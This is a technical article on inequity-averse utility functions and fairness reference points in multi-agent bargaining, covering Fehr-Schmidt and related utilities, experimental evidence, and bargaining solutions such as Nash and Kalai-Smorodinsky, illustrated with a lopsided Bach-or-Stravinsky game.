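# Inequity-averse utilities and fairness reference points in multi-agent bargaining

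## The bargaining problem and what a fairness term adds to it

Inequity aversion is a willingness to give up payoff to bring a division closer to one that counts as fair. An inequity-averse utility represents this willingness as the agent's own payoff minus a penalty that grows as the division departs from a reference allocation, such as equal payoffs. Economists use these utilities to explain behavior such as people turning down money in laboratory experiments. Engineers build them into software agents that share resources or bargain with other agents.

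Anyone who specifies or evaluates a bargaining agent with a fairness term in its utility needs to know what to include in the specification, when it produces the intended division, and what makes it fail. The answers rest on an older theory of bargaining in which the agents have no concern for fairness.

### The bargaining problem

Two parties face a bargaining problem when they can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the examples of trade between two nations and wage talks between an employer and a union. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) adds the example of two companies that each train a system to negotiate on their behalf and deploy it without coordinating with each other.

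*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) formally defines a bargaining problem by a set of feasible payoffs and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the parties can reach through some agreement, and the disagreement point is the pair they get if they reach none. Agent i's payoff, v_i, is what it gets from an outcome before any fairness term is applied. Nash and Roth call this quantity utility, but once fairness terms are added, it is safer to reserve that word, and the symbol U_i, for what the agent maximises, including the fairness penalty.

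Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, describe the customary next step of shifting the payoffs so that the disagreement point is at zero and every payoff measures a gain over having no deal. They also require at least one feasible point at which everyone gains, since otherwise there is nothing to bargain about. Nash's version further simplifies the problem by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This rules out threats and means that neither party can manipulate the disagreement point.

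The parties can also agree to let chance decide. Nash treats the payoff of a lottery as the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' payoffs, which follows if each party's preferences over risks meet some consistency conditions. Any point on the straight line between two feasible points is then also feasible, which makes the feasible set convex. The Pareto frontier is the part of the set's edge from which no party can gain without another losing, and a deal on it is called efficient.

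### The running example

Stastny and colleagues illustrate the bargaining problem with a lopsided version of "Bach or Stravinsky", a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about which one. The two agents simultaneously choose B or S. If both choose B, agent 1 gets 4 and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0, which is the disagreement point.

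If both agents expect B, neither switches, because switching alone would cut agent 1's reward from 4 to 0 and agent 2's from 1 to 0. The same reasoning holds when both expect S. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, which de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, define as situations in which no agent can increase its own reward by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. In a third equilibrium, agent 1 picks B two times in three and agent 2 picks B one time in three, so they choose different options in five rounds out of nine. Their average rewards are 4/3 and 2/3, which is worse for both than coordinating on either B or S, so an equilibrium can lie well below the frontier.

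With agent 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0,0), (2,2) and (4,1). The frontier is the edge from (2,2) to (4,1), which lies on the line v_2 = 3 − v_1/2. A lottery that puts probability p on both agents choosing B gives expected payoffs of (2 + 2p, 2 − p). Agent 1 prefers the right-hand end of the frontier and agent 2 the left-hand end. Along the frontier, agent 1 gains two units of payoff for each unit agent 2 gives up. No point in the triangle gives agent 2 more than agent 1.

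The lottery has to be joint. If both agents see the same fair coin, their expected payoffs are (3, 1.5), the middle of the frontier. If each tosses its own coin, their choices match only half the time and their expected payoffs are (1.5, 0.75).

Self-interest and efficiency do little to narrow down the possible agreements. Both agents prefer every point on the frontier to no deal, and no point on it is better than another for both of them. This problem is general. De Jong and colleagues, for example, discuss a game in which two players each claim a share of a common sum. Each gets what they claimed unless the claims together exceed the sum, in which case both get nothing. Any pair of claims that adds up to the sum is an equilibrium, however unequal. Both players claiming everything is also an equilibrium, because neither can then get more than zero by claiming less.

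Symmetry sometimes helps agents agree on an outcome. In the ordinary version of Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs (3,2) and (2,3), tossing a coin that both agents can see gives each 2.5 on average, and Stastny and colleagues point out that this is optimal under every impartial way of scoring the outcomes. The payoffs (4,1) and (2,2) are not mirror images, so symmetry gives no such reason to toss a coin. The agents' only conflict is over which outcome to coordinate on, because neither can gain by deviating once they have coordinated, as it could in a prisoner's dilemma.

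### What a common scale assumes

In Nash's theory, comparing the two agents' payoffs has no meaning, even when both get 2 by choosing S. An agent's payoff numbers record how it ranks outcomes and lotteries, and once the disagreement point is at zero, multiplying all of one agent's numbers by the same positive factor does not change that ranking. If agent 2's numbers are doubled, the two coordinated outcomes become (4,2) and (2,4). Agent 2's preferences are the same, but payoffs are now equal under the fair coin, at (3,3), instead of when both choose S. An agent built to seek equal payoffs would therefore press for a different deal only because the units changed.

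How much this matters depends on the rule for scoring outcomes. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these rules by the comparisons between agents they require. Favoring the worst-off agent requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much. Adding payoffs requires that one unit mean the same for everyone. Multiplying agents' gains over a fixed benchmark requires no comparison between them, so in the example the product is largest at the fair coin both before and after the doubling. Rules that trade off the average against inequality require the most comparison, and Hall and colleagues accept them only where gains and losses come in the same measurable units and one can tell when two agents are doing equally well.

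An inequity-averse utility belongs with the demanding rules because it subtracts a gap between two agents' payoffs from one agent's payoff, which requires a common unit. That unit is stipulated in the running example, but a real specification needs a justification for both the unit and the zero point. The zero point matters because payoffs measured from the disagreement point are equal when both parties gain equally from the deal, whatever they owned beforehand.

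### What the fairness term changes

Nash wrote of fair bargains, but his bargainers each maximise their own payoff, and fairness comes in through conditions on the solution, such as equal treatment of parties in identical positions. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a standard for a whole society, judging social arrangements by how the worst-off person fares. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) makes fairness part of the individual's preferences. A person in this model dislikes having less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislikes having more. These preferences are self-centred, meaning that the person does not care about inequality among other people.

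The fairness term has two weights. The envy weight α sets how strongly an agent dislikes being behind, and the guilt weight β sets how strongly it dislikes being ahead. The labels envy and guilt are in current use in the field, including in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026).

If equal payoffs are the reference and agent 2 has an envy weight of 1, its utility falls by one for each unit by which its payoff trails agent 1's. At (4,1) it trails by 3, so its utility is 1 − 3 = −2. Its utility without a deal is zero, so it now prefers walking away to accepting (4,1), even though that deal gives it a payoff of 1. At (2,2) the payoffs are equal and its utility stays at 2. The feasible payoffs are the same as before, and only the agents' ranking of them has changed. A large enough guilt weight can also make agent 1 stop preferring (4,1). Either change can push the bargain toward (2,2), but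 envy does so by making agent 2 willing to walk away, which risks leaving both agents without a deal.

All of this requires a reference allocation, the division from which an agent measures being ahead or behind. Fehr and Schmidt regard the choice of reference as ultimately an empirical question about social comparison. For laboratory experiments they assume the equal split, because subjects enter as equals, know nothing about each other and receive their roles at random. Two trading companies, or two software agents with different tasks and different outside options, meet none of those conditions, so the agent's designer has to choose and justify a reference. One candidate is the leximin point, the feasible allocation that makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. In the running example it coincides with the equal split at (2,2), though this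 should not be expected in general.

The fairness term also means that agents need more information. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. A selfish agent uses that knowledge to predict what the other will accept, but an inequity-averse agent also needs it to work out its own preferences.

### Describing people, designing agents, scoring outcomes

Formulas with a fairness term serve three purposes, and a good deal of confusion comes from carrying conclusions from one to another.

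The first use of a fairness term is to describe how people bargain. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a sum and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount. Fehr and Schmidt report that across many experiments most offers lie between 40 and 50 per cent, almost none fall below 20 per cent, and responders frequently reject the low ones. The weights in their utility function are claims about people that evidence can count against, and so is their assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt.

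A designer who gives an agent its own preferences chooses the weights and then tests whether the agent behaves as intended. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) takes as one of its starting points a method that lowers a learning agent's reward at each step according to how far its recent rewards trail or exceed those of the others. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines an agent's own reward with the other's in a single function, with one coefficient for selfishness and another for fairness. The chosen weights need not match human data, so an agent with more guilt than envy may be a sensible design even if that pattern would be unusual in a person. Human data still matter when the counterpart is human. De Jong and colleagues argue that agents that ignore fairness may fail to reach their goals when they deal with people, and for that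 reason they recommend descriptive models as a basis for designing agents.

The third purpose is to score outcomes for a group, using a rule called a welfare function. The rule belongs to whoever oversees the group rather than to a party in the bargain. Hall and colleagues describe a grid operator who must cut back several solar producers and could minimise the total loss, minimise the largest individual loss, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of what each producer may still feed in. Baek and Farias consider a planner who divides the burden of experimenting with drug doses among groups of patients. Stastny and colleagues observe that, in the running example, three familiar welfare functions are maximised at three different points on the frontier.

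| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose S | (2, 2) | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin seen by both | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| Both choose B | (4, 1) | **5** | 1 | 4 |

Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where bargainers follow different principles. Impartial welfare functions still rule out some efficient outcomes. For example, none of them selects (1,11) over (15,10), though both are efficient.

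A welfare function can also include an inequality penalty, which makes it easy to mistake for an agent's utility. Stastny and colleagues train some of their agents on a welfare function that adds both payoffs and subtracts a weight times the gap between the agents' running rewards. In the example, a one-shot version with a weight of one half gives 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 when both choose B and 4 when both choose S, so it favours S. If agent 1 has a guilt weight of one half, its utility is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 at B and 2 at S, so it still prefers B. The weight and the gap are the same in both calculations, but the welfare function adds both agents' payoffs before subtracting the penalty, while agent 1's utility starts from its own payoff alone.

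Both formulas need the payoff part. Hall and colleagues show that the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, ranks costs of (3,3) as better than costs of (1,2), even though both agents are worse off at (3,3). In the running example, a score based only on the gap between payoffs would rank no deal equal to (2,2) and above (4,1).

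## Writing the utility function

The usual starting point is the utility that Fehr and Schmidt proposed to explain laboratory behavior. For agent i in a group of n agents, it is

U_i = v_i − α_i/(n − 1) · Σ_j max(0, v_j − v_i) − β_i/(n − 1) · Σ_j max(0, v_i − v_j)

Both sums run over the n − 1 other agents. The agent starts from its own payoff. The envy term adds up how far it trails each agent that has more, averages this over all the others and multiplies the result by α_i. The guilt term does the same with β_i for agents that have less. With two agents the formula shrinks to

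U_i = v_i − α_i max(0, v_j − v_i) − β_i max(0, v_i − v_j)

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β_i ≤ α_i, so envy is at least as strong as guilt, and that 0 ≤ β_i < 1. The lower bound on β_i excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but find that they hardly affect the outcome of the games in the paper. At β_i = 1, an agent that is ahead would be willing to give up a unit of its own payoff to shrink its lead, which they consider implausible. They see no reason to cap α_i. An agent that is behind will give up one unit if this reduces the other agent's payoff by at least (1 + α_i)/α_i units, so with α_i = 4 it will give up 1 unit to reduce the other's payoff by 1.25.

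A designer can depart from most of these restrictions, but the cap on guilt is worth keeping. If the guilt weight exceeds that cap, an agent that is ahead of everyone gains utility by destroying some of its own payoff.

Dividing by n − 1 keeps the influence of fairness the same in groups of any size, but it gives each comparison less weight. If a third agent joins the running example and the payoffs are (4,1,1), agent 2's average shortfall is 1.5 instead of 3, so its envy weight has to be twice as large for it to reject the deal. Some papers omit the division. *Why Should Majority Voting Be Unfair?* (Breitmoser and Tan, 2017) does so and accordingly caps the guilt weight at 1/(n − 1). Anyone using weights from such a paper in the formula above needs to multiply them by n − 1 first.

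### The weights at which a choice changes

Suppose agent 1 can choose between (4,1) and (2,2). At (4,1) it receives 3 more than agent 2, so its utility is 4 − 3β_1. At (2,2) its utility is 2. It chooses (2,2) only if β_1 exceeds 2/3.

This threshold depends on the frontier. If the agent who is ahead gives up one unit and the other gains s units, the lead shrinks by 1 + s and the first agent's utility changes by −1 + β(1 + s), so it makes the sacrifice only if β exceeds 1/(1 + s). In the running example s is 1/2, so the threshold is 2/3. When two agents divide a fixed sum, s is 1 and the threshold falls to 1/2, which is why Fehr and Schmidt read β = 0.5 as indifference between keeping a dollar and handing it over. An agent with β_1 = 0.6 would thus split a fixed sum equally but still prefer (4,1) to (2,2). A guilt weight that worked in one bargaining problem may therefore fail in another where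 payoff moves between the agents at a different rate.

Agent 2's utility at (4,1) is 1 − 3α_2. No deal gives it zero, so it refuses (4,1) if α_2 exceeds 1/3. More generally, an agent that is behind refuses any deal that gives it less than α/(1 + α) of the other's payoff. With α_2 = 1 this fraction is one half, so agent 2 refuses every point on the frontier to the right of the fair coin's point, (3,1.5).

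De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, derive the corresponding rule for a fixed sum R and build it into bargaining software. The worst-off of n agents accepts if it gets at least αR/(nα + n − 1). With α = 0.6, this minimum is about 27 per cent of R for two agents and 16 per cent for three.

The two thresholds in the running example are far apart, so the same moderate concern for fairness can make one agent refuse a deal that the other still wants. If an engineer sets α = β = 0.5 for both agents, agent 1 still prefers (4,1) to (2,2), while agent 2 would rather have nothing than accept (4,1).

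In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) add a moral term to the Fehr-Schmidt utility, based on the payoff an agent would get if its counterpart used the same strategy. They prove that in the ultimatum game an agent refuses some positive offers if and only if its envy weight, α, is positive. The moral term can raise the lowest offer an envious agent accepts, but it cannot make an agent without envy refuse a positive offer. A designer who wants an agent that never refuses a positive offer can therefore set α to zero and keep only the guilt term.

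Because the penalty is linear, no guilt weight makes agent 1 prefer a compromise to both ends of the frontier. If a joint lottery puts probability p on both agents choosing B, agent 1's utility at the resulting point is 2 + p(2 − 3β_1). This is highest at one end of the frontier unless β_1 = 2/3, when agent 1 is indifferent along the whole of it. If the penalty is instead 2/9 times the squared lead, agent 1 likes the fair coin best. Fehr and Schmidt note that some people's choices in dictator games, where one person divides a sum and the other has no say, suggest a nonlinear dislike of being ahead.

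### Comparing with the average, or helping the worst-off

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, assume that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. For a given payoff of its own, an agent with this utility is happiest when its share of the total is 1/n, however the rest is divided among the others. Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, point out that someone who receives exactly the average is therefore equally content whether everyone else does too or some are rich and some poor. A Fehr-Schmidt agent would be less content in the second case, because it dislikes both having less than the rich and having more than the poor.

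Because a share has no units, a penalty based on it doesn't grow with the stakes. Suppose an agent subtracts from its payoff 20 times the squared difference between its share and one half. At (4,1), agent 2's share is one fifth and its penalty of 1.8 exceeds its payoff of 1, so it refuses. At (8,2), its share and penalty are the same but its payoff is 2, so it accepts. A Fehr-Schmidt agent makes the same choice at both scales, because its penalty doubles along with its payoff. If there is no deal, the share is zero divided by zero, so the designer has to set its value by convention.

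In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin weight the other party's payoff according to who is ahead. An agent that is ahead maximises (1 − ρ)v_i + ρv_j, and one that is behind maximises (1 − σ)v_i + σv_j. A further parameter lowers the weight on the other's payoff if the other has behaved badly. *Distribution*, a chapter of teaching notes on behavioural economics, points out that without this parameter the formula is the two-agent Fehr-Schmidt utility with β = ρ and α = −σ. Inequity aversion makes σ negative, so an agent that is behind wants the other to have less, whereas Charness and Rabin's favoured case, social-welfare preferences, makes σ positive but no larger than ρ, so the agent always welcomes a gain for the other and cares most when the other is worse off.

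For larger groups this becomes a concern for the total and for the smallest payoff. One way to write it is

U_i = (1 − λ)v_i + λ(δ · smallest payoff + (1 − δ) · sum of payoffs)

with λ and δ between 0 and 1. In the running example agent 1 gives up (4,1) for (2,2) if λ(1 + 2δ) exceeds 2. With all the social weight on the smallest payoff, that means λ above 2/3, the same threshold as for guilt. With all of it on the sum, agent 1 never gives up (4,1), which has the larger total.

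Agent 2 never prefers no deal to (4,1), since the deal raises its own payoff, the smallest payoff and the sum. It even prefers (4,1) to (2,2) if λ(1 − δ) exceeds one half. This makes the Charness-Rabin utility attractive for an agent that must not destroy value. But unless the designer adds the response to bad behavior, the agent cannot credibly refuse when the other side presses for a lopsided deal.

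### Replacing equality with another reference

None of these formulas can represent an unequal division as fair, yet people often consider one fair. De Jong and colleagues describe ultimatum experiments in which one player was much wealthier than the other, and people offered less to wealthy opponents and accepted less from poor ones. Mutluer (2017), in *Asymmetric Fair Divisions in Rubinstein Bargaining*, gives the example of partners who contributed unequally to a jointly produced sum and consider it fair to divide the sum in proportion to their contributions.

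Mutluer keeps the envy and guilt weights but measures each party's payoff against its own fair share r_i:

U_i = v_i − α_i max(0, r_i − v_i) − β_i max(0, v_i − r_i)

Mutluer also describes an earlier model by Birkeland and Tungodden, which gives shortfall and excess the same weight. Fehr and Schmidt's weights do not transfer directly to Mutluer's formula. When two parties divide a fixed sum, each unit that one gains widens the gap between them by two units but moves the gainer only one unit from its own fair share. A Fehr-Schmidt guilt weight of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a weight of 1 in Mutluer's formula.

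Comparing an agent's payoff with its own reference payoff works when the sum is fixed, because one party's payoff then determines the other's, but in the running example the total varies. Suppose the reference payoffs are (3,1.5) and the agents toss separate coins, which gives them (1.5,0.75) on average. Under Mutluer's formula, both agents would count as unfairly treated, although each gets half of its reference payoff.

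A proportional form avoids this by comparing the fractions of their reference payoffs that the two agents receive:

U_i = v_i − α_i r_i max(0, v_j/r_j − v_i/r_i) − β_i r_i max(0, v_i/r_i − v_j/r_j)

This formula is an illustration adapted from Fehr and Schmidt, not an established model. Multiplying by r_i converts the difference between the fractions back into agent i's own units. If r_1 and r_2 are equal, they cancel and the formula reduces to the two-agent Fehr-Schmidt utility. Otherwise, agent i compares its payoff with r_i/r_j times the other agent's payoff. Only the ratio of the reference payoffs matters, so (4,1) and (8,2) are equivalent references. Every r_i must be positive, because the formula divides by zero if the reference gives an agent nothing beyond its disagreement payoff.

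The table gives the weights at which the two agents change their choices under three reference points. An agent refuses a deal when it prefers no deal. The table does not show how to choose among the reference points.

| Reference r | Agent 2 refuses (4,1) if | Agent 1 refuses (2,2) if | Agent 1 prefers r to (4,1) if | Agent 2 prefers r to (2,2) if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | α_2 > 1/3 | never | β_1 > 2/3 | same deal |
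| (3, 1.5) | α_2 > 1 | α_1 > 1 | β_1 > 1/2 | β_2 > 1/2 |
| (4, 1) | never | α_1 > 1/3 | same deal | β_2 > 2/3 |

With (4,1) as the reference, agent 1 is the one that may walk away from the equal payoffs (2,2). At those payoffs, agent 2 gets twice its reference payoff and agent 1 gets half of its own, so agent 1's utility is 2 − 6α_1. The guilt threshold generalises to 1/(1 + s·r_i/r_j), where s is again the other agent's gain per unit that agent i gives up.

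The proportional form also makes it less important to measure payoffs in a common unit. If agent 2's payoffs double and r_2 doubles with them, v_2/r_2 stays the same and neither agent changes its choices. This holds for a reference point that scales with the units, such as the point with the largest product of payoffs, but not for the equal split.

A designer might instead subtract the reference and compare v_1 − r_1 with v_2 − r_2. This form also reduces to Fehr-Schmidt when r_1 = r_2, but it penalises disagreement itself. With r = (4,1) and no deal, agent 1 is 4 below its reference payoff and agent 2 is 1 below, so agent 1 counts as behind by 3 and its utility is −3α_1. At (2,2) agent 1 is 2 below and agent 2 is 1 above, so the gap is still 3 and agent 1's utility is 2 − 3α_1. Agent 1 therefore accepts (2,2) however large α_1 is, whereas in the proportional form it refuses once α_1 exceeds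 1/3. Adding a constant to bring the utility of no deal back to zero would not help, because it would raise the utility of every deal by the same amount.

Mutluer's model avoids this problem because it sets the utility of permanent disagreement to zero instead of calculating it from the formula. For any other form, one can check for the problem by substituting the disagreement point into the finished utility function and seeing whether a penalty appears.

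### Expected and realised payoffs

When a deal includes a lottery, the penalty can apply to the agents' expected payoffs or to the payoffs they end up with. If r = (3,1.5), the agents' expected payoffs from a fair coin that both see, then a penalty on expected payoffs is zero and the agents' utilities are 3 and 1.5.

If the penalty applies to realised payoffs, neither outcome of the coin flip is fair. At (4,1), agent 2 gets 1 when its fair payoff given agent 1's is 2, so its penalty is α_2. At (2,2), it gets 2 when its fair payoff is 1, so its penalty is β_2. Its expected penalty is therefore (α_2 + β_2)/2. Agent 1's deviations are twice as large, so its expected penalty is α_1 + β_1.

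With equal payoffs as the reference, the two methods agree in this example. Agent 2 is behind by 3 at (4,1) and level at (2,2), so its average penalty is 1.5α_2, the same as the penalty on the expected payoffs (3,1.5). The methods differ only when a lottery puts the same agent ahead in some outcomes and behind in others, and the penalty on realised payoffs is then always larger.

Applying the inequity penalty to expected payoffs seems natural for agents that use lotteries to reach a fair division, but it can make an agent prefer a lottery to every one of its outcomes. If agent 2 has weights α_2 = 1.2 and β_2 = 0.8, its utility is −0.2 at (4,1), 1.2 at (2,2) and 1.5 for the coin toss between them, so it prefers the toss to either result. An agent that values a lottery as the average of its outcomes' utilities cannot have this preference. Bargaining results that assume such averaging hold here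 for the payoffs v_i, but not for U_i.

If agent 2 re-evaluates its position after the coin lands on B, it faces payoffs of (4,1), which give it a utility below zero, and it can prevent a deal on its own by choosing S. To avoid this reversal, the designer has to bind agent 2 to the result or have it keep judging fairness by the payoffs it expected when it agreed. Penalising realised payoffs also avoids the reversal, but makes the agents averse to every lottery whose outcomes fall on both sides of the reference point. The same choice arises for a learning agent that takes its penalty step by step.

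### Which utility fits human choices

Results from the ultimatum game cannot settle which utility function describes people best. Charness and Rabin observe that a responder who rejects a low offer both reduces inequality and punishes the proposer. They ran 29 games in which 467 participants made 1,697 decisions, many of which separated these motives. Few participants gave up money to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payoff. About half gave up money to increase inequality when doing so cost them little and raised the total payoff. Participants also withdrew their generosity from people who had behaved selfishly, and Charness and Rabin concede that their own utility function cannot explain rejected offers without this reciprocity.

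Engelmann and Strobel removed any chance to retaliate. In 13 treatments, 586 students in introductory economics courses in Berlin picked one of three ways to divide money among three people. In most treatments, they picked before learning which person they would be, and only the choice made by the student who became person 2 counted.

In one treatment, person 2 chose among three divisions. Person 2 received 8 marks in each, while the other two people received 16 and 5, 13 and 3, or 10 and 1. A Fehr-Schmidt agent with at least as much envy as guilt picks the last division, which gives both the richest and the poorest person less. One of the 30 participants picked it, and 21 picked the first, which is best for both of the other people. In a variant, person 2 received 7 marks in the first division and 9 in the last, and 23 of 30 still picked the first.

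Fehr-Schmidt inequity aversion did better when Engelmann and Strobel compared it only with the Bolton-Ockenfels utility. Across two treatments in which a middle earner could redistribute from rich to poor, 60 per cent made the choice Fehr and Schmidt predict and 23 per cent made the one Bolton and Ockenfels predict. But the Fehr-Schmidt choice also gave the poorest person the most. In a statistical model of the pooled choices, the total payoff and the smallest payoff had clear effects, and the envy and guilt terms had no significant additional effect.

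In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) replied that economics students are an unusual group. They repeated a treatment in which the chooser always gets the lowest payoff, so concern for the worst-off cannot influence the choice.

| Participants | Chose the largest total | Chose the most equal division |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin economics students (Engelmann and Strobel) | 60% | 33% |
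| Munich economics and business students | 58% | 28% |
| Munich students of other subjects | 25% | 54% |
| Zurich non-economists, including bank employees | 33% | 52% |

Fehr and colleagues also object to the statistical model. The envy and guilt terms, the total payoff and the chooser's own payoff are linearly dependent, so the analyst must drop one, and that choice determines which motives look significant. Their reply supports inequity aversion as a motive for many people, but also shows that no single pair of weights describes a population. A model of human counterparts needs a mix of types, with shares estimated from people like those the agent will meet.

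Utilities that depend only on payoffs have a more basic limit, which is that no choice of α, β or r can explain why people choose differently when the payoffs from each option stay the same. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which this happens. In one, about 70 per cent of dictators gave something to a poorer recipient. When dictators could also take a dollar from the recipient, the usual gift of $2.50 was no longer popular, although only 20 per cent took the dollar. Responders in the ultimatum game also turn down more offers when the instructions call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff".

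Breitmoser and Tan's experiment comes closest to bargaining in a group. A randomly chosen proposer divided €24 among three players, and the proposal passed if one of the other two accepted. In the first version, a rejection led to a new round with 95 per cent probability and otherwise left everyone with nothing. In the second, a rejection ended the game and paid each player €7.60, the amount a selfish player could expect from continuing in the first version. Selfish proposers in both versions should therefore offer one voter €7.60 and the other nothing.

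If players judge realised payoffs, inequity aversion predicts a lower price for a vote in the version with further rounds. A voter who rejects in that version may end up with nothing while the other two share the money, so an inequity-averse voter should accept a low offer. In the one-round version, rejection guarantees equal payoffs, so the voter should require a higher one. With α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the normalised form, Breitmoser and Tan's equations give a price of about €6.43 with further rounds and €11.20 without. The 108 participants, who each played ten games of one version, showed no such gap. Proposers offered the better-paid voter an average of €8.60 with further rounds and €8.84 without, and offered the other voter about €4 in both versions.

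The utility that fitted best was what Breitmoser and Tan call reference-dependent altruism. A player adds others' payoffs to its own, giving them a low weight while its own payoff is below a reference point and a high weight once it reaches that point. They classed 48 per cent of participants as altruists whose reference point is the other player's payoff, and 45 per cent as altruists whose reference point is the payoff they expected before the game. They put the inequity-averse at around 10 per cent in their summary and at 7.2 per cent in the detailed estimate. That group's estimated weights on envy (0.004) and guilt (0.056) were so small that its members are hard to distinguish from selfish players.

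Reference-dependent altruism also predicted choices better than inequity aversion did in the experiments by Engelmann and Strobel and by Charness and Rabin. This makes it a strong candidate for modelling human voters, but it is not a direct substitute for an envy term, because an agent with this utility and nonnegative weights accepts any positive offer when refusing would leave everyone with nothing.

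## Choosing and computing the reference allocation

An agent's penalty is zero at its reference allocation, so choosing the reference means choosing the division that the agent treats as fair. Bargaining theory offers several rules for picking one point from a feasible set. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that such a rule can predict where a negotiation will end or prescribe a compromise, as an arbitrator would. A designer needs a prescriptive rule to choose a reference.

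### The candidates in the running example

In the running example, every candidate lies on the frontier, the line v_2 = 3 − v_1/2 from (2,2) to (4,1).

The egalitarian solution gives both agents the largest equal payoffs possible, (2,2). This is also the leximin point.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the agents' gains over disagreement. Along the frontier the product is v_1(3 − v_1/2), which peaks at v_1 = 3, giving the solution (3,1.5). Baek and Farias explain that, under the Nash standard, a shift in payoff is an improvement if one agent's gain grows by a larger percentage than the other's shrinks. A small step along the frontier from (2,2) toward (3,1.5) raises agent 1's payoff by twice the percentage that agent 2 loses, while at (3,1.5) the two percentages are equal.

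The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of their best attainable gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. An agent's best attainable gain is the most it could gain from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than under disagreement, which is 4 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. The largest possible fraction here is three quarters, which again gives (3,1.5).

The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of payoffs, which is largest at (4,1).

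Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agree here because the problem becomes symmetric when each agent's payoff is divided by its best gain. The ends of the frontier are then (0.5,1) and (1,0.5). Any efficient rule that doesn't depend on units and treats symmetric agents alike must pick the midpoint.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, give an example that separates them. Ann and Bob divide a chocolate cake and a peanut butter cake. Ann likes both equally, while Bob is allergic to peanuts. Ann should clearly get the peanut butter cake, but they can argue about the chocolate one:

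- Bob can say that without his allergy they would have taken one cake each, and since Ann doesn't mind which she gets, he should have all the chocolate. This is the Nash solution.
- Ann can say that the peanut butter cake is irrelevant to Bob, so they should halve the only cake they both want. This is the solution of Perles and Maschler, another rule that ignores units.
- Kalai-Smorodinsky gives Bob two thirds of the chocolate cake and Ann one third, so that each gets two thirds of the most they could have had.

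### What each rule gives up

Economists compare these rules by the axioms they satisfy. An axiom is a property that a rule should have in every bargaining problem. Pareto optimality requires the chosen point to be efficient. Symmetry requires equal payoffs when swapping the agents leaves the problem unchanged. Scale invariance requires that changing one agent's units rescale that agent's payoff and have no other effect. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to choose the same deal when other deals are removed. Individual monotonicity requires that an agent not end up with less when new deals are added that leave the range of payoffs open to the other agents unchanged.

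The table covers two agents and a convex feasible set. Most of these results appear in work by Stastny and colleagues and in Driesen's *Truncated Leximin solutions* (2016). The utilitarian row is for the case where only one point has the largest sum of utilities.

| Rule | Pareto optimality | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence | Individual monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
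| Leximin | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Nash | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Nash proved that his rule is the only one with the first four properties, and Kıbrıs gives a short version of the argument. The payoffs can be rescaled so that the Nash point becomes (1,1). The feasible set then lies on or below the line v_1 + v_2 = 2, since mixing (1,1) with a feasible point above that line would give a larger product. This set can be enlarged to a symmetric one bounded by the same line. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the rule to choose (1,1) in the larger set, and independence then requires the same choice in the smaller one.

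The cake example shows that under the Nash rule, adding an option can leave someone worse off. If Ann's payoff from both cakes together is 1 and Bob's payoff from the chocolate cake is 1, the Nash point is (0.5, 1). If a new option gives Ann 1 and Bob 0.7, the Nash point moves to (1, 0.7) and Bob loses, even though every earlier option is still available and Ann's range of payoffs is the same. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, both gain, going from about 0.67 each to 0.81.

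The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not satisfy independence. If the agents in the running example could no longer reach the part of the frontier beyond (3,1.5), the Nash rule would still choose that point. But agent 1's best gain would fall from 4 to 3, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky point would move to about (2.57,1.71). Some theorists consider this an advantage. Driesen recounts Luce and Raiffa's objection that independence makes a rule too unresponsive when one agent loses the ability to demand more. For a designer, though, the reference then depends on extreme deals that nobody expects to choose, and a party might shift it by misreporting them.

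Some improvements to an outcome's payoffs leave an agent worse off under Kalai-Smorodinsky, although Stastny and colleagues state monotonicity in a stronger form that rules this out and list Kalai-Smorodinsky as satisfying it. For example, if the payoffs when both agents choose B were (6,1) instead of (4,1), the Kalai-Smorodinsky point would be about (4.29,1.43), and agent 2 would get less than its previous 1.5.

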